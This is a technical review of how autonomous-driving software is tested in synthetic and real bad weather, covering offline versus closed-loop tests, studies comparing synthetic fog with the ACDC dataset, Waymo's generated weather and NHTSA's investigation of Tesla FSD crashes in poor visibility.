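In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the first study with a different method. They trained their own versions of Autumn and Chauffeur to drive both the Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled car, and a simulated copy of it around an 11-metre track. To make the cars fail, they applied 18 of the Common Corruptions recipes to the live camera images. For each failure, they scored only the last three seconds (63 frames) before the car left the road. They matched each frame with the most similar training image from the same part of the track and took the human driver's steering angle for that image as correct.

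| Test | Model | Both tests pass | Only closed-loop test fails | Only offline test fails | Both tests fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan, 50 scenarios | Autumn | 4 | 22 | 0 | 24 |
| PreScan, 50 scenarios | Chauffeur | 9 | 17 | 0 | 24 |
| PreScan, 90 scenarios | Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| PreScan, 90 scenarios | Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| PreScan, 90 scenarios | Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |
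| Simulated Donkey Car | Autumn | 18 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Simulated Donkey Car | Chauffeur | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Physical Donkey Car | Autumn | 14 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Physical Donkey Car | Chauffeur | 13 | 0 | 5 | 18 |

(In the last row, the published table has 2 and 16 instead of 0 and 18, but its own totals and the text support the figures here.)

The offline and simulation tests disagreed on 34% to 63% of the PreScan scenarios. In all but two of these disagreements, the model passed offline but left the lane in simulation. In one case, the steering error was below 1 degree on every frame, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 m. The two exceptions were borderline, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that the cars passed in simulation only because the road was too short for them to drift further.

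An offline pass was weak evidence of safety. In the 90-scenario study, 77% of the cases that passed offline failed in the closed loop, compared with 97% of those that failed offline. The team also used more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation to look for conditions under which offline testing would be enough. No rule was more than 71% accurate at predicting when the two tests would agree.

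Part of the disagreement probably comes from the offline limit, which was roughly four times too lenient. Ul Haq's team wanted the steering error that would move a car 1 m sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, and calculated about 2.5 degrees. That calculation assumes the car travels in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course. A car with its front wheels turned by 2.5 degrees keeps curving, and by the drift formula it would move almost 4 m sideways. An error of about 0.6 degrees is enough to move it 1 m. The team reports that halving the limit does not change its conclusions, but half the limit is still about twice the correct value.

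Stocco and colleagues object to averaging the errors. If a model is 0.5 degrees off for 57 seconds and 10 degrees off for the next three, its average error is just under 1 degree, so it passes even if the car runs off the road. When they averaged over the whole lap, as the original study had, the offline test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 simulated failures and 9 of Chauffeur's. They also point out that the autopilot and the model follow different paths, so the offline images differ from those the model received as it left the road.

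However, their own method can explain closed-loop failures but cannot replace the closed-loop test, because nobody knows which three seconds to examine until the car has left the road. The choice of those seconds also partly explains the high agreement. Just before the car leaves the road, its camera is near the edge, where a human would steer back sharply, so the model's error is likely to be large. DeepTest and DeepRoad use recordings of a driver who stayed in the lane, which makes them more like the PreScan offline test.

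Tests with the physical car also showed that a large error can be harmless. On one right-hand bend, Autumn steered 16 degrees where the human driver had steered about 10, but the car got round safely. Such differences in driving style caused offline false alarms in 9 of the 36 normal cases. The normal cases for each model came from a single lap, so this rate is uncertain.

### From the simulator to a physical car

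A closed-loop simulator can also mispredict which tests make a physical car fail. For *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella gave the simulated and physical Donkey Cars the same image corruptions and adversarial examples. They later reported that 60% of the results carried over. In *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco (2026) gives 58% for the corruptions alone, with the other 42% appearing only in the simulator or only on the physical car.

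The two cars' steering angles had similar distributions, but their positions on the track differed. A tester who compared only the angles would have missed the difference in position. The Donkey Car drives at about 5 km/h on a printed mat, so the 60% may not apply to full-size cars.

The type of driving software also affects how much a simulator can be trusted. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that a system sometimes fails in simulation but succeeds in reality, and sometimes the reverse. According to Stocco, end-to-end models looked worse in simulation than they were, while modular systems looked better. Results matched reality most closely when the researchers inserted simulated obstacles into a real car's camera views.

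Testers can alter the weather in a real car's sensor data in the same way. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes feeding altered data from cameras and LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances) into a moving vehicle's software. Stocco demonstrates the method on a Volkswagen Passat, and the failures include oversteering and leaving the road. The program has to alter each image before the car needs the next one, because testers can't pause a real car as Baresi's team paused its simulator.

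### Baresi's 600 failures

Baresi and colleagues ran their closed-loop experiment in the Udacity simulator. At each step, a distilled network redraws the camera view, the driving model steers using the redrawn image, and the simulator moves the car.

They tested DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and a model based on a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that relates distant parts of an image to each other. They chose nine conditions by training an autoencoder on the driving models' training images and measuring how badly it reproduced the altered images. Four models, nine conditions and three editing strategies make 108 runs, each of 2,000 simulation steps. The table shows the number of collisions and lane departures, with the conditions closest to the training data on the left.

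| Strategy | Sunny, summer, afternoon | Autumn, desert, winter | Dust storm, forest, night | Total | Per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 | 11.4 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 | 2.7 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 | 2.6 |
| All | 69 | 168 | 363 | 600 | 5.6 |

In the simulator's own conditions, the same four models failed 31 times. Baresi's team describes the 600 failures as 20 times more, but does not state how many runs produced the 31. The simulator offers different times of day, as well as rain, snow and fog. If the baseline covered between four and eight conditions, it took 16 to 32 runs and averaged one to two failures per run. The altered images would then have caused about three to six times as many failures per run.

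The location of the failures is better evidence that the method finds something new. The team divided the track into 40 sectors. Under the simulator's own conditions, no model failed in more than 17.5% of the sectors, but Epoch failed in 87.5% with instruction editing in the hardest conditions. Some bends that looked safe in the ordinary simulator were therefore unsafe in some altered scenes.

### Harder conditions or artefacts

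Instruction editing caused 411 of the 600 failures, although human raters had found its images the least realistic. This may be because it makes the conditions harder. Its failures rise steadily from familiar conditions to unfamiliar ones, as expected if a dust storm is harder to drive in than sunshine. Plain inpainting is also an unusually easy test because its diffusion model leaves the road unchanged.

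The other explanation is that the models react to artefacts. Refinement also repaints the road, but more realistically, and it caused fewer than a quarter as many failures in the same nine conditions. The autoencoder that Baresi's team used to choose the conditions also reproduced the instruction-edited images worst, with an average error of up to 0.218, compared with 0.082 for refinement. But this error measures only how unfamiliar an image is, so it could be high because of either a thick dust storm or a badly painted road.

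The vision transformer failed 49 times with instruction editing, 46 with refinement and 33 with inpainting, so the strategy made little difference to it. The three convolutional models together failed 362, 46 and 64 times with the same strategies. Convolutional networks rely more on local patterns, as Baresi and colleagues note, so they may be more sensitive to odd textures in the instruction-edited images. This difference between models favours the artefact explanation but doesn't settle it, because real dust and darkness also change textures.

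With instruction editing in the hardest conditions, Epoch drove on average 2.18 times as far from the lane centre as normal, but its steering was much smoother, with a jerkiness score 0.41 times the normal value. A model that had stopped responding to bends would produce this pattern.

To decide between the explanations, a tester could mix frames from just before each failure with frames from successful drives and ask people which ones look wrong. These should be the frames that the driving model received. Baresi's raters saw images from the original diffusion models, but the cars drove on images from the distilled networks, which can add their own artefacts.

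### Red lights and clean LiDAR

Baresi and colleagues also tried their method on city driving in the CARLA simulator. They tested InterFuser, which combines three camera views with LiDAR and controls the steering, accelerator and brakes. In ten scenarios without altered images, it committed no traffic infractions. Under the nine altered conditions, it ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles. The average share of the route it completed fell from 84% to 78%, though even without altered images, traffic jams had limited some drives to as little as 13% of the route.

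There were nine altered conditions and only one original, so the altered drives had more chances to go wrong. If each scenario ran once per condition, the 28 infractions occurred over 90 altered drives, or about 0.3 per drive. At that rate, the ten unaltered drives would have produced about three. They produced none, which suggests a real difference but does not firmly establish one.

Some of the red-light failures may also come from invalid images. The team's check compares only the areas of the traffic lights, so an image could pass even if the distilled network had turned a red light grey or green without changing its shape. In that case, the car would be right to keep going.

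Baresi's team altered the camera images but left the LiDAR data in clear weather, arguing that the two sensors remain consistent because the altered images preserve the scene's content. The sensors do agree on the positions of cars and pedestrians, but not on the weather, so InterFuser could still locate vehicles by laser when its cameras showed dust. The results fit this explanation, because most of the infractions were for running red lights, and LiDAR can detect a car ahead but not the colour of a traffic light. The three collisions may therefore understate the danger of real dust. The mismatch could also cause failures that would not happen on a real road, if the software handles conflicting sensors badly.

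Testers can also alter LiDAR data. A LiDAR scanner sends out laser pulses and records each reflection as a point in space, and these points together form a point cloud. LiRTest, which Guo, Feng and Chen presented in 2022, applies weather effects and affine transformations to point clouds and checks the output of 3D object detection models. It exposed errors in several of them.

Fog affects a laser more than a camera because the pulse has to travel to the object and back. In the fog with 50 m visibility from the earlier example, 22% of the light from an object 25 m away reaches the camera. If the fog weakens laser light equally, only 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5%, of the pulse survives the round trip. Weak reflections disappear from the point cloud, while droplets close to the scanner can add false points. To keep the two sensors consistent, the tester has to use the same fog density and distances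 for both. LiRTest alters only the LiDAR data, so a car with both sensors gets the opposite mismatch, with clear-weather camera images and bad-weather laser data.

### Tyre grip

Baresi and colleagues left out snow and rain because repainting the camera image does not change the tyres' grip, which strongly affects how a car must drive. The highest speed at which a car can take a flat bend of radius r without sliding is √(μ·g·r), where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With μ = 0.8, a plausible value for dry asphalt, a car can take a 50-metre bend at up to 71 km/h. With μ = 0.2, as on packed snow, the limit is 36 km/h. If a tester only paints the road white, a simulated car that takes the bend at 60 km/h will pass, although a real car would slide off the snowy road.

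A simulator that models tyres can lower the friction when it changes the image. The correct steering angle may then differ from the one in sunshine, but a closed-loop test still works because it measures whether the car stays in its lane and avoids collisions. The driving model must also control the speed so that it can slow down for bends.

Baresi's team kept "winter" among its nine conditions, and an image generator may well add snow when given that word. If it did, those runs tested whether the models could follow a road that looked snowy while the tyres gripped as if it were dry.

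## Comparing synthetic weather with real weather

A model may fail in synthetic fog but work well in real fog, or the reverse. Researchers need correctly labeled images of real bad weather to measure how often this happens, and these are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the real test sets relatively small, citing Foggy Driving, with 101 images, as an example. Some researchers run the same models on synthetic and real weather and compare the scores. Others train a model on synthetic weather and measure whether it improves in real weather.

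### Real fog, rain, snow and night in ACDC

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) contains 4,006 labelled images of real driving conditions, about 1,000 each for fog, rain, snow and night. The same researchers had earlier made Foggy Cityscapes. For ACDC, they drove around Switzerland for several days, mostly in towns, and kept only the stretches where the condition was severe. Each recording has a single condition, so the foggy images contain no rain, snow or darkness. Professional annotators assigned the pixels to the 19 Cityscapes classes, such as road, car and person, which took an average of 3.3 hours per image.

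Each of these images has a clear-weather partner. For every drive in bad weather or at night, the team drove the same route by day in clear weather, and the camera logged its GPS position both times. A program then paired positions from the two drives so that the paired points were as close together as possible over the whole route. The simpler method of matching each point to its nearest neighbour could pick an image from the wrong pass if a route goes through the same junction twice.

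ACDC's annotators first labelled only what they could recognise with certainty in each bad-weather image, then used the matching clear image and the surrounding video to label more. The dataset marks the pixels whose labels changed in the second step. Testers can use these marks to separate a model's avoidable errors from errors in places where fog or darkness hid the scene even from people.

The paired images differ in more than the weather. Cars and pedestrians moved between the two drives. The camera sat behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, but in front of it at night and in clear weather. A model may find fewer cars in the foggy image because fewer were there.

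### Fifteen corruptions compared with ACDC

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested segmentation models trained on ordinary Cityscapes images to measure how well their scores on synthetic images predict their scores on ACDC. The paper gives no total, but it lists 26 combinations of network design and backbone (the part that extracts features from the image) for Cityscapes. The team ran some at two image sizes.

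The synthetic test applied 15 types of corruption from Common Corruptions to Cityscapes images that the models had not seen in training. It used severity 3 out of 5 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong.

The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). The IoU for a class is the number of pixels that both the model and the annotators marked as that class, divided by the number that either of them marked as that class. The mIoU is the average over all classes, and 100% is perfect.

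The team calculated the Pearson correlation between the models' synthetic and real scores, which is 1 if the real scores rise in a straight line with the synthetic ones. The last two columns of the table are estimates from standard formulas. The range is a 95% confidence interval for 26 independent models. The final column shows how often the synthetic scores would put two randomly chosen models in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

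| Synthetic images | Real images | Correlation | Likely range | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 recipes | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59% |

The true uncertainty is larger than the ranges in the table, because many of the models are closely related. Six of them, for example, are versions of SegFormer with backbones of different sizes. For fog and night, even the ranges in the table include zero.

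The weak result for night is unsurprising because the brightness recipe makes images lighter, so that result is not evidence against methods that darken a scene and add street lamps. None of the 15 recipes imitates rain, which is one of ACDC's four conditions.

ACDC was also recorded with a different camera and in different towns from Cityscapes. A model that performs poorly with a new camera will score lower on ACDC whatever the weather, which could weaken the correlations. But a generally better model may score higher on everything, which would strengthen them.

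To separate these effects, the team could have checked whether synthetic scores predict ACDC results better than clear-weather scores do, but it does not report this comparison. There is some reason to expect synthetic scores to be the better predictor. Sakaridis and colleagues found that HRNet, which scored 80.4% on the clear-weather Cityscapes dataset, scored only 35.3% on ACDC without further training, less than the older RefineNet's 43.7%.

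### Rankings and failure rates

A high correlation helps a tester choose between models, but it does not reveal how often any of them will fail. Suppose that four invented models fail on these shares of synthetic foggy images, and consider two possible sets of results in real fog:

| Model | Synthetic fog | Real fog, first possibility | Real fog, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | 20% |
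| B | 4% | 2% | 30% |
| C | 6% | 3% | 40% |
| D | 8% | 4% | 50% |

In both cases, the correlation between synthetic and real failure rates is 1 and model A is the best choice. But model A fails on 1% of real foggy images in one case and 20% in the other, and the tester cannot tell from the synthetic results which case is true. The tester needs some real foggy images to learn how synthetic failure rates convert into real ones. Even then, the conversion may not hold for a fifth model with a different design.

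Rankings can also change from one condition to another. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) added controlled amounts of fog, darkness, rain and snow to street images from KITTI and ran three vehicle detectors on them. They required an F1 score of at least 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1 that here accounts for both missed vehicles and false detections.

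| Detector | Clear images | Fog and darkness |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 |

In the last column, the fog has a visibility of about 100 m by the team's formula, and the darkness is at its strongest setting. The order of the detectors is completely reversed, and the best detector in clear weather is the only one that misses the requirement. An average over 15 corruptions could hide a reversal like this. All these results come from edited images, so the order in real fog at night might be different again.

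### Frost as a substitute for fog

Models' scores on synthetic frost predicted their scores in real fog much better than their scores on synthetic fog did. The frost recipe lays a partly transparent photograph of frost over the image. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that this change may affect models in a moderately similar way to fog. The windscreen may also contribute, since ACDC's foggy images were all shot through one, and damp or dirty glass hides patches of the view somewhat as frost does. The fog recipe ignores distance, so it leaves out the main feature of real fog.

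Frost may instead be a good test of general robustness. If the models that cope best with frost also cope best with real snow and darkness, the correlation has little to do with fog. The team could test this by comparing frost with ACDC's other three conditions, but it reports only the comparison with fog. The correlation could also be due to chance, because fifteen recipes and four real conditions give 60 possible correlations, and with so few models some will be high by luck.

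How realistic a recipe looked was a poor guide to whether it worked. Synthetic snow had the highest correlation of all, although the team points out that it looks quite different from real snow. A tester could reasonably use frost to help choose a segmentation model for a foggy region. But a failure on a frosted image is not evidence that the model will fail in fog, let alone at a particular visibility.

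Agnihotri and colleagues' figures show that synthetic corruptions are a useful first guide to which segmentation models will do well in bad weather overall, and a good guide for snow. For fog and night, the matching corruptions are only slightly better than guessing. These findings are narrower than the conclusion they draw from the average correlation, that researchers "do not need to go into the wild to capture images" of such conditions. They later write that synthetic corruptions are not reliable for every condition, which they needed real images from ACDC to discover.

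*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, repeats the recommendation even though it describes the correlations for fog and brightness as weak. It also tests 61 object detectors, but only on synthetic corruptions, so it cannot show whether the substitution works for detectors. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset with three calibrated fog densities, is more cautious and advises checking any result obtained with the dataset against real measurements before applying it to real fog.

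### Retraining as a test of realism

If synthetic fog resembles real fog, a model trained on it should improve in real fog. Early retraining experiments did not test this, because the researchers measured the improvement on additional synthetic images.

In DeepTest, retraining nearly halved the Epoch model's error in synthetic fog and rain, but the test images were made from the same drive with the same filters as the training images. Tian and colleagues also split these images at random, using 66% for training, so about 88% of the test images had at least one adjacent frame in the training set. The model could therefore do well by memorising nearly identical images. On the unaltered images, its error fell only from 0.10 to 0.09.

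In a more demanding test, Baresi and colleagues trained their four driving models for up to 50 more epochs on a mixture of original images and images altered by diffusion, then ran the models in the simulator's own weather. Collisions and lane departures fell by an average of 35.2%, and by 81.7% in fog. The simulator draws fog differently from the diffusion model, so some of what the driving models learned carried over from one kind of synthetic fog to another.

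It is unclear how much of the gain came from the altered images, because the team does not report a comparison with models trained for the same extra time on the original images alone. The four models had also failed only 31 times in the simulator's weather before retraining, so a 35% reduction would be about 11 fewer failures. The simulator's fog may also differ from real fog in ways that matter to a driving model.

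### Synthetic training and real test images

Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, tested the idea on real fog. They used the fog equation to add fog to 270,000 clear-weather images from Waymo and trained a detector for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists on them. They then tested the detector on 1,140 real foggy images from another collection, Seeing Through Fog, and measured its accuracy by mean average precision, where 1 is perfect.

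| Training images | Score in real fog |
|---|---|
| Waymo, clear | 0.065 |
| Waymo, synthetic fog with 150 m visibility | 0.063 |
| Waymo, synthetic fog with 50 to 300 m visibility | 0.059 |
| KITTI, clear | 0.060 |
| KITTI, synthetic fog from an earlier method | 0.060 |

Training on synthetic fog gave no benefit in real fog with either dataset, but all five scores are very low. A detector trained on only about 800 real images from Seeing Through Fog scored 0.255 on the images held back for testing. The unfamiliar camera and roads probably lowered the other detectors' scores, which could hide a modest benefit from the synthetic fog.

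Synthetic fog was more useful when Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on it first and on real fog afterwards. At the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, these detectors scored between 0.236 and 0.249, worse than the one trained only on real fog. At ten times that rate, they scored between 0.257 and 0.267. The paper gives only one score for the detector trained on real fog alone, so the higher rate might have improved that detector too.

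The same study also tested whether more realistic fog is more useful for training. In 440 comparisons, people judged the new fog more realistic than the earlier method's fog 93% of the time. Yet when detectors were trained on one kind of synthetic fog or the other and then on real fog, the detectors' scores did not differ significantly. Mohamed and Huang infer that realistic-looking images are not necessarily better for training. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they gave both methods the same distance estimates before training the detectors. The training experiment therefore compared mainly the fog's colour and brightness, whereas people had also seen differences in how it covered the sky and distant objects.

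In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick of Bosch avoided the problem of the unfamiliar camera by starting with a segmentation model already trained on ACDC's clear images. They replayed simulated drives in different weather to get matching pairs of images, improved some of them with a diffusion model, and trained a relative of UNIT on the results. This network turned ACDC's real clear images into fog, rain, snow and night scenes. For comparison, they made a second set with simple filters, such as slanted lines and blur for rain, much as DeepTest had done. The table gives the segmentation model's mIoU on real ACDC images.

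| Added to the clear training images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| Simple filters | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| Simple filters and generated images | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| Real bad weather and night | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 |

Synthetic images helped most at night, where they closed more than 60% of the gap to training on real images. They helped a little in rain and snow and not at all in fog. Averaged over these four difficult conditions, the simple filters closed 28% of the gap, and adding the generated images lowered this to 24%, so the more elaborate method gave no advantage in the conditions it was built for. Shapiro and colleagues report an overall gain of 1.39 points, but much of this comes from the 3.15-point improvement on clear images.

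Their results for object detection were similar. The best synthetic training set was made without the diffusion step, which they had added to make the images more photorealistic. A detector trained on that set scored 33.9 in difficult conditions, compared with 33.3 for one trained with simple filters and 39.1 for one trained on real images.

Other researchers have reported more success. Ruck and colleagues list several studies in which training on synthetic weather improved results on real bad-weather images. These include the original work on Foggy Cityscapes and a study by Rothmeier and colleagues that used scenes from the image generator Midjourney. In the Rothmeier study, simple overlays helped little and sometimes made results worse, the opposite of what the Bosch team found. The Bosch team started from a much stronger baseline, a large model already trained on images from ACDC's camera,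 so there was less room for improvement.

### Why better scores do not prove realism

A model can improve in fog without having trained on anything that looks like fog. When Shapiro and colleagues trained a detector on ACDC's clear images plus one kind of real weather, they got these scores in real fog:

| Added training images | Detection score in real fog |
|---|---|
| Real fog | 44.6 |
| Real night | 46.2 |
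| Real rain | 51.1 |
| Real snow | 51.4 |
| Synthetic fog | 46.5 |

The score does not measure realism, since synthetic fog scored higher than real fog, and snow scored higher still. The detector must have gained something else from the snow and rain images, perhaps more useful examples of cars and pedestrians, since fewer people are out in fog. The test is also small, with only about 100 foggy images.

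ACDC's own segmentation results are more intuitive but call for similar caution. DeepLabv3+, a widely used network, scored 45.7% in real fog after training on Cityscapes. Training on 400 real foggy images raised this to 68.7%, but training on 400 rainy images instead raised it to 65.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on fog. Some of it probably came from adapting to ACDC's camera and Swiss roads.

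The same paper tested a model trained on Foggy Cityscapes. It scored 45.6% in real fog, slightly less than the 46.4% of RefineNet, which had trained on clear images. The two models may differ in more than their training data, however. A model that also used real foggy images from Zurich reached 51.2%, but a model adapted to night driving reached 50.7% without any special training for fog.

A retraining study can show whether synthetic images are useful for training, but to test realism, researchers would have to keep the scenes, the camera and the number of images the same and change only the weather. They should also include a set with an unrelated alteration, such as noise or frost. If training on that set improves performance in real fog just as much, the benefit does not come from the realism of the synthetic fog.

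### Individual failures at the same place

Testers use altered images to find particular faults, but neither correlations nor retraining can show whether a particular violation would also happen in real weather. Checking this requires synthetic and real images of the same place. ACDC's image pairs allow such a check, at least for segmentation. Ruck and colleagues took their photographs from ACDC but compared only the appearance of the images, not the output of a driving model.

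A tester could extend this to the model's errors as follows:

1. Estimate the density of the real fog. Suppose the contrast between lane marking and asphalt is 66 brightness steps at 10 m and 27 at 25 m. By the fog equation, β is ln(66/27)/15, or about 0.06, which means a visibility of 50 m. Comparing two distances within one image largely cancels out the camera's exposure.
2. Add fog of that density to the clear partner image.
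3. Run the model on the clear, synthetic foggy and real foggy images.
4. Compare only things that stay in place, such as the road, kerbs and buildings, because the traffic has changed.
5. Repeat the comparison with two clear drives along the same route, to measure how much the output changes without any fog.

For the last step, the tester needs several drives along each road. Li and colleagues mention one such collection, CATS-V2V, which has ten drives in varying weather and light at each of ten places.

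Suppose the test covers 200 places and gives these invented results:

| | Fails in real fog | Passes in real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in synthetic fog | 12 | 18 |
| Passes in synthetic fog | 28 | 142 |

The failure rates look similar, at 15% in synthetic fog and 20% in real fog, but only 12 of the 30 failures in synthetic fog are also among the 40 in real fog. A developer who fixed every failure found in synthetic fog could still have a model that fails at the other 28 places in real fog.

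## Use by companies and regulators

A company whose cars drive the same streets every day can compare synthetic and real weather at the same place far more easily than a university group can. Waymo's robotaxis, for example, had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026. But Waymo has published only demonstrations of its generated weather, not comparisons of this kind.

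### Waymo's generated weather

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Engineers can change the simulated car's route and the layout of the road and traffic, and they can change the weather or time of day with a written prompt. Waymo's examples include cloudy, foggy, rainy, snowy and sunny weather, six times of day, and extreme scenes such as a tornado and a flooded cul-de-sac.

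The simulator produces LiDAR data as well as camera images, which could avoid the mismatch in Baresi's city tests, where the camera images showed dust but the LiDAR data stayed clear. Waymo's cars also carry radar, which fog hardly affects, so a foggy test without radar would understate what the car can detect. The announcement does not mention radar output.

Waymo can also convert ordinary dashcam video, including footage from Norway, into a simulation of what its own sensors would record. It says this process gives "the highest degree of realism and factuality" because it starts from real footage. That is plausible for the camera images, but a dashcam has no laser, so the model has to estimate what a LiDAR scanner would have measured through falling snow.

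It is unclear whether the simulated data is used mainly for training or for testing. Waymo writes that simulating rare events prepares its driving software and creates a more rigorous safety benchmark, but it does not explain how the results affect decisions to release new software. If the same generator produces both the training and test data, good test results may not carry over to real fog.

Waymo's announcement includes no measurement of realism and does not give the visibility in metres for its foggy scenes. A convincing video of a foggy street does not show whether the software makes the same mistakes in generated fog as in real fog. Waymo could test this by comparing the software's mistakes in both on the same streets.

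Wayve and Nvidia have comparable tools. Wayve's GAIA-2 lets engineers choose the weather and time of day, but it produces no LiDAR data. Nvidia's Cosmos Transfer, released in 2025, turns inputs such as depth maps and simulator images into realistic video, with the weather set by a prompt. Nvidia promotes it largely as a source of training data.

### What approval rules ask for

Baresi and colleagues cite two documents, which differ in legal force, as requiring extensive coverage of the operational design domain. One of them, ISO 21448, is a voluntary standard published in full in 2022 to replace a preliminary version from 2019. It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working camera that cannot see through fog. Song and colleagues summarize its objective as testing all relevant scenarios, especially the critical ones.

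UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021 and binding in the countries that apply it, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision by the driver. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and required a forward detection range of at least 46 m. The system must also recognize conditions that shorten this range and respond, for example by slowing down or handing over to the driver. In fog with 50 m visibility, a car 46 m away keeps only about 6% of its contrast according to the fog equation, so a camera would barely meet the requirement.

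Testers can easily cover many conditions without testing how severe each one can get. Baresi's team took its conditions from the lists of scenery and environmental conditions in another standard, ISO 34505. Testing with a prompt for "foggy" covers the fog entry on such a list, but it doesn't show whether the driving model can drive at 200 m visibility, or at 50 m.

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles. According to Song and colleagues, EU type approval requires manufacturers to define performance requirements, test against them, maintain a safety management system and validate any simulation tools they use. The regulation lists five headings for assessing the credibility of virtual tests, which also appear in UN guidelines for automated driving. The last column of the table applies these headings to synthetic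 fog.

| Heading | Question about the simulation | Evidence a tester could give for synthetic fog |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can it simulate, and what can it not? | It covers daytime fog, but not headlight glare or spray |
| Accuracy | How closely does it reproduce real data? | Failures in real and synthetic fog of the same density |
| Correctness | Are its data and algorithms sound? | Checked distances, and visibility measured again in the finished images |
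| Usability | What skills and training do its users need? | A procedure that a second team has repeated |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit this vehicle and its design domain? | The vehicle's own camera, on the roads and at the speeds it is meant for |

Accuracy is the hardest property to show, because showing it requires recordings of real fog. The evidence also becomes outdated when the company retrains its image generator or changes the camera. Testers who use a diffusion model should archive the images themselves, since the same prompt can produce a different image later.

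### The US investigation of Tesla

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars instead of seeking government approval before sale, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates suspected defects afterwards. One of its investigations concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes under a driver's supervision.

Tesla's FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view has degraded. NHTSA wants to know whether this software recognizes poor visibility and warns the driver in time.

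The crash that led to the investigation happened just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023 on Interstate 17 in Rimrock, Arizona, according to the police account in CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. Two vehicles had collided and blocked the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the 4Runner and one of the two, Johna Story, aged 71, who died. Police did not charge the Tesla's driver, because the sun had been in the driver's eyes. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* attributes the earlier collision to sun glare too. (NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November, perhaps because 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in universal time.)

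Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. The agency opened its investigation on 17 October 2024, covering four crashes and an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. In each crash, the car had entered an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

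On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The case then covered nine crashes, including the fatal one, and 3,203,754 vehicles, a number that had grown partly because NHTSA had added newer models. The agency also planned to examine six more incidents. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes reviewed so far, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

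Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned that the system falls short even with the update. The agency also believes Tesla may have under-reported crashes, because limitations in its data prevented the company from identifying them consistently.

Nine crashes are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published how far FSD has driven in fog, glare or dust. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by weather.

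That request was part of a letter with 24 numbered questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In several of them, NHTSA asks for figures that a good synthetic test would produce, including the maximum distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with the visibility or fog density for each figure. It also asks how many training and test examples show fog, glare or dust, and how often the detection software is right or wrong. False warnings matter because drivers may learn to ignore them. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

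NHTSA also asks Tesla whether various public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". If that described the design domain, a test could be valid with fog of any thickness.

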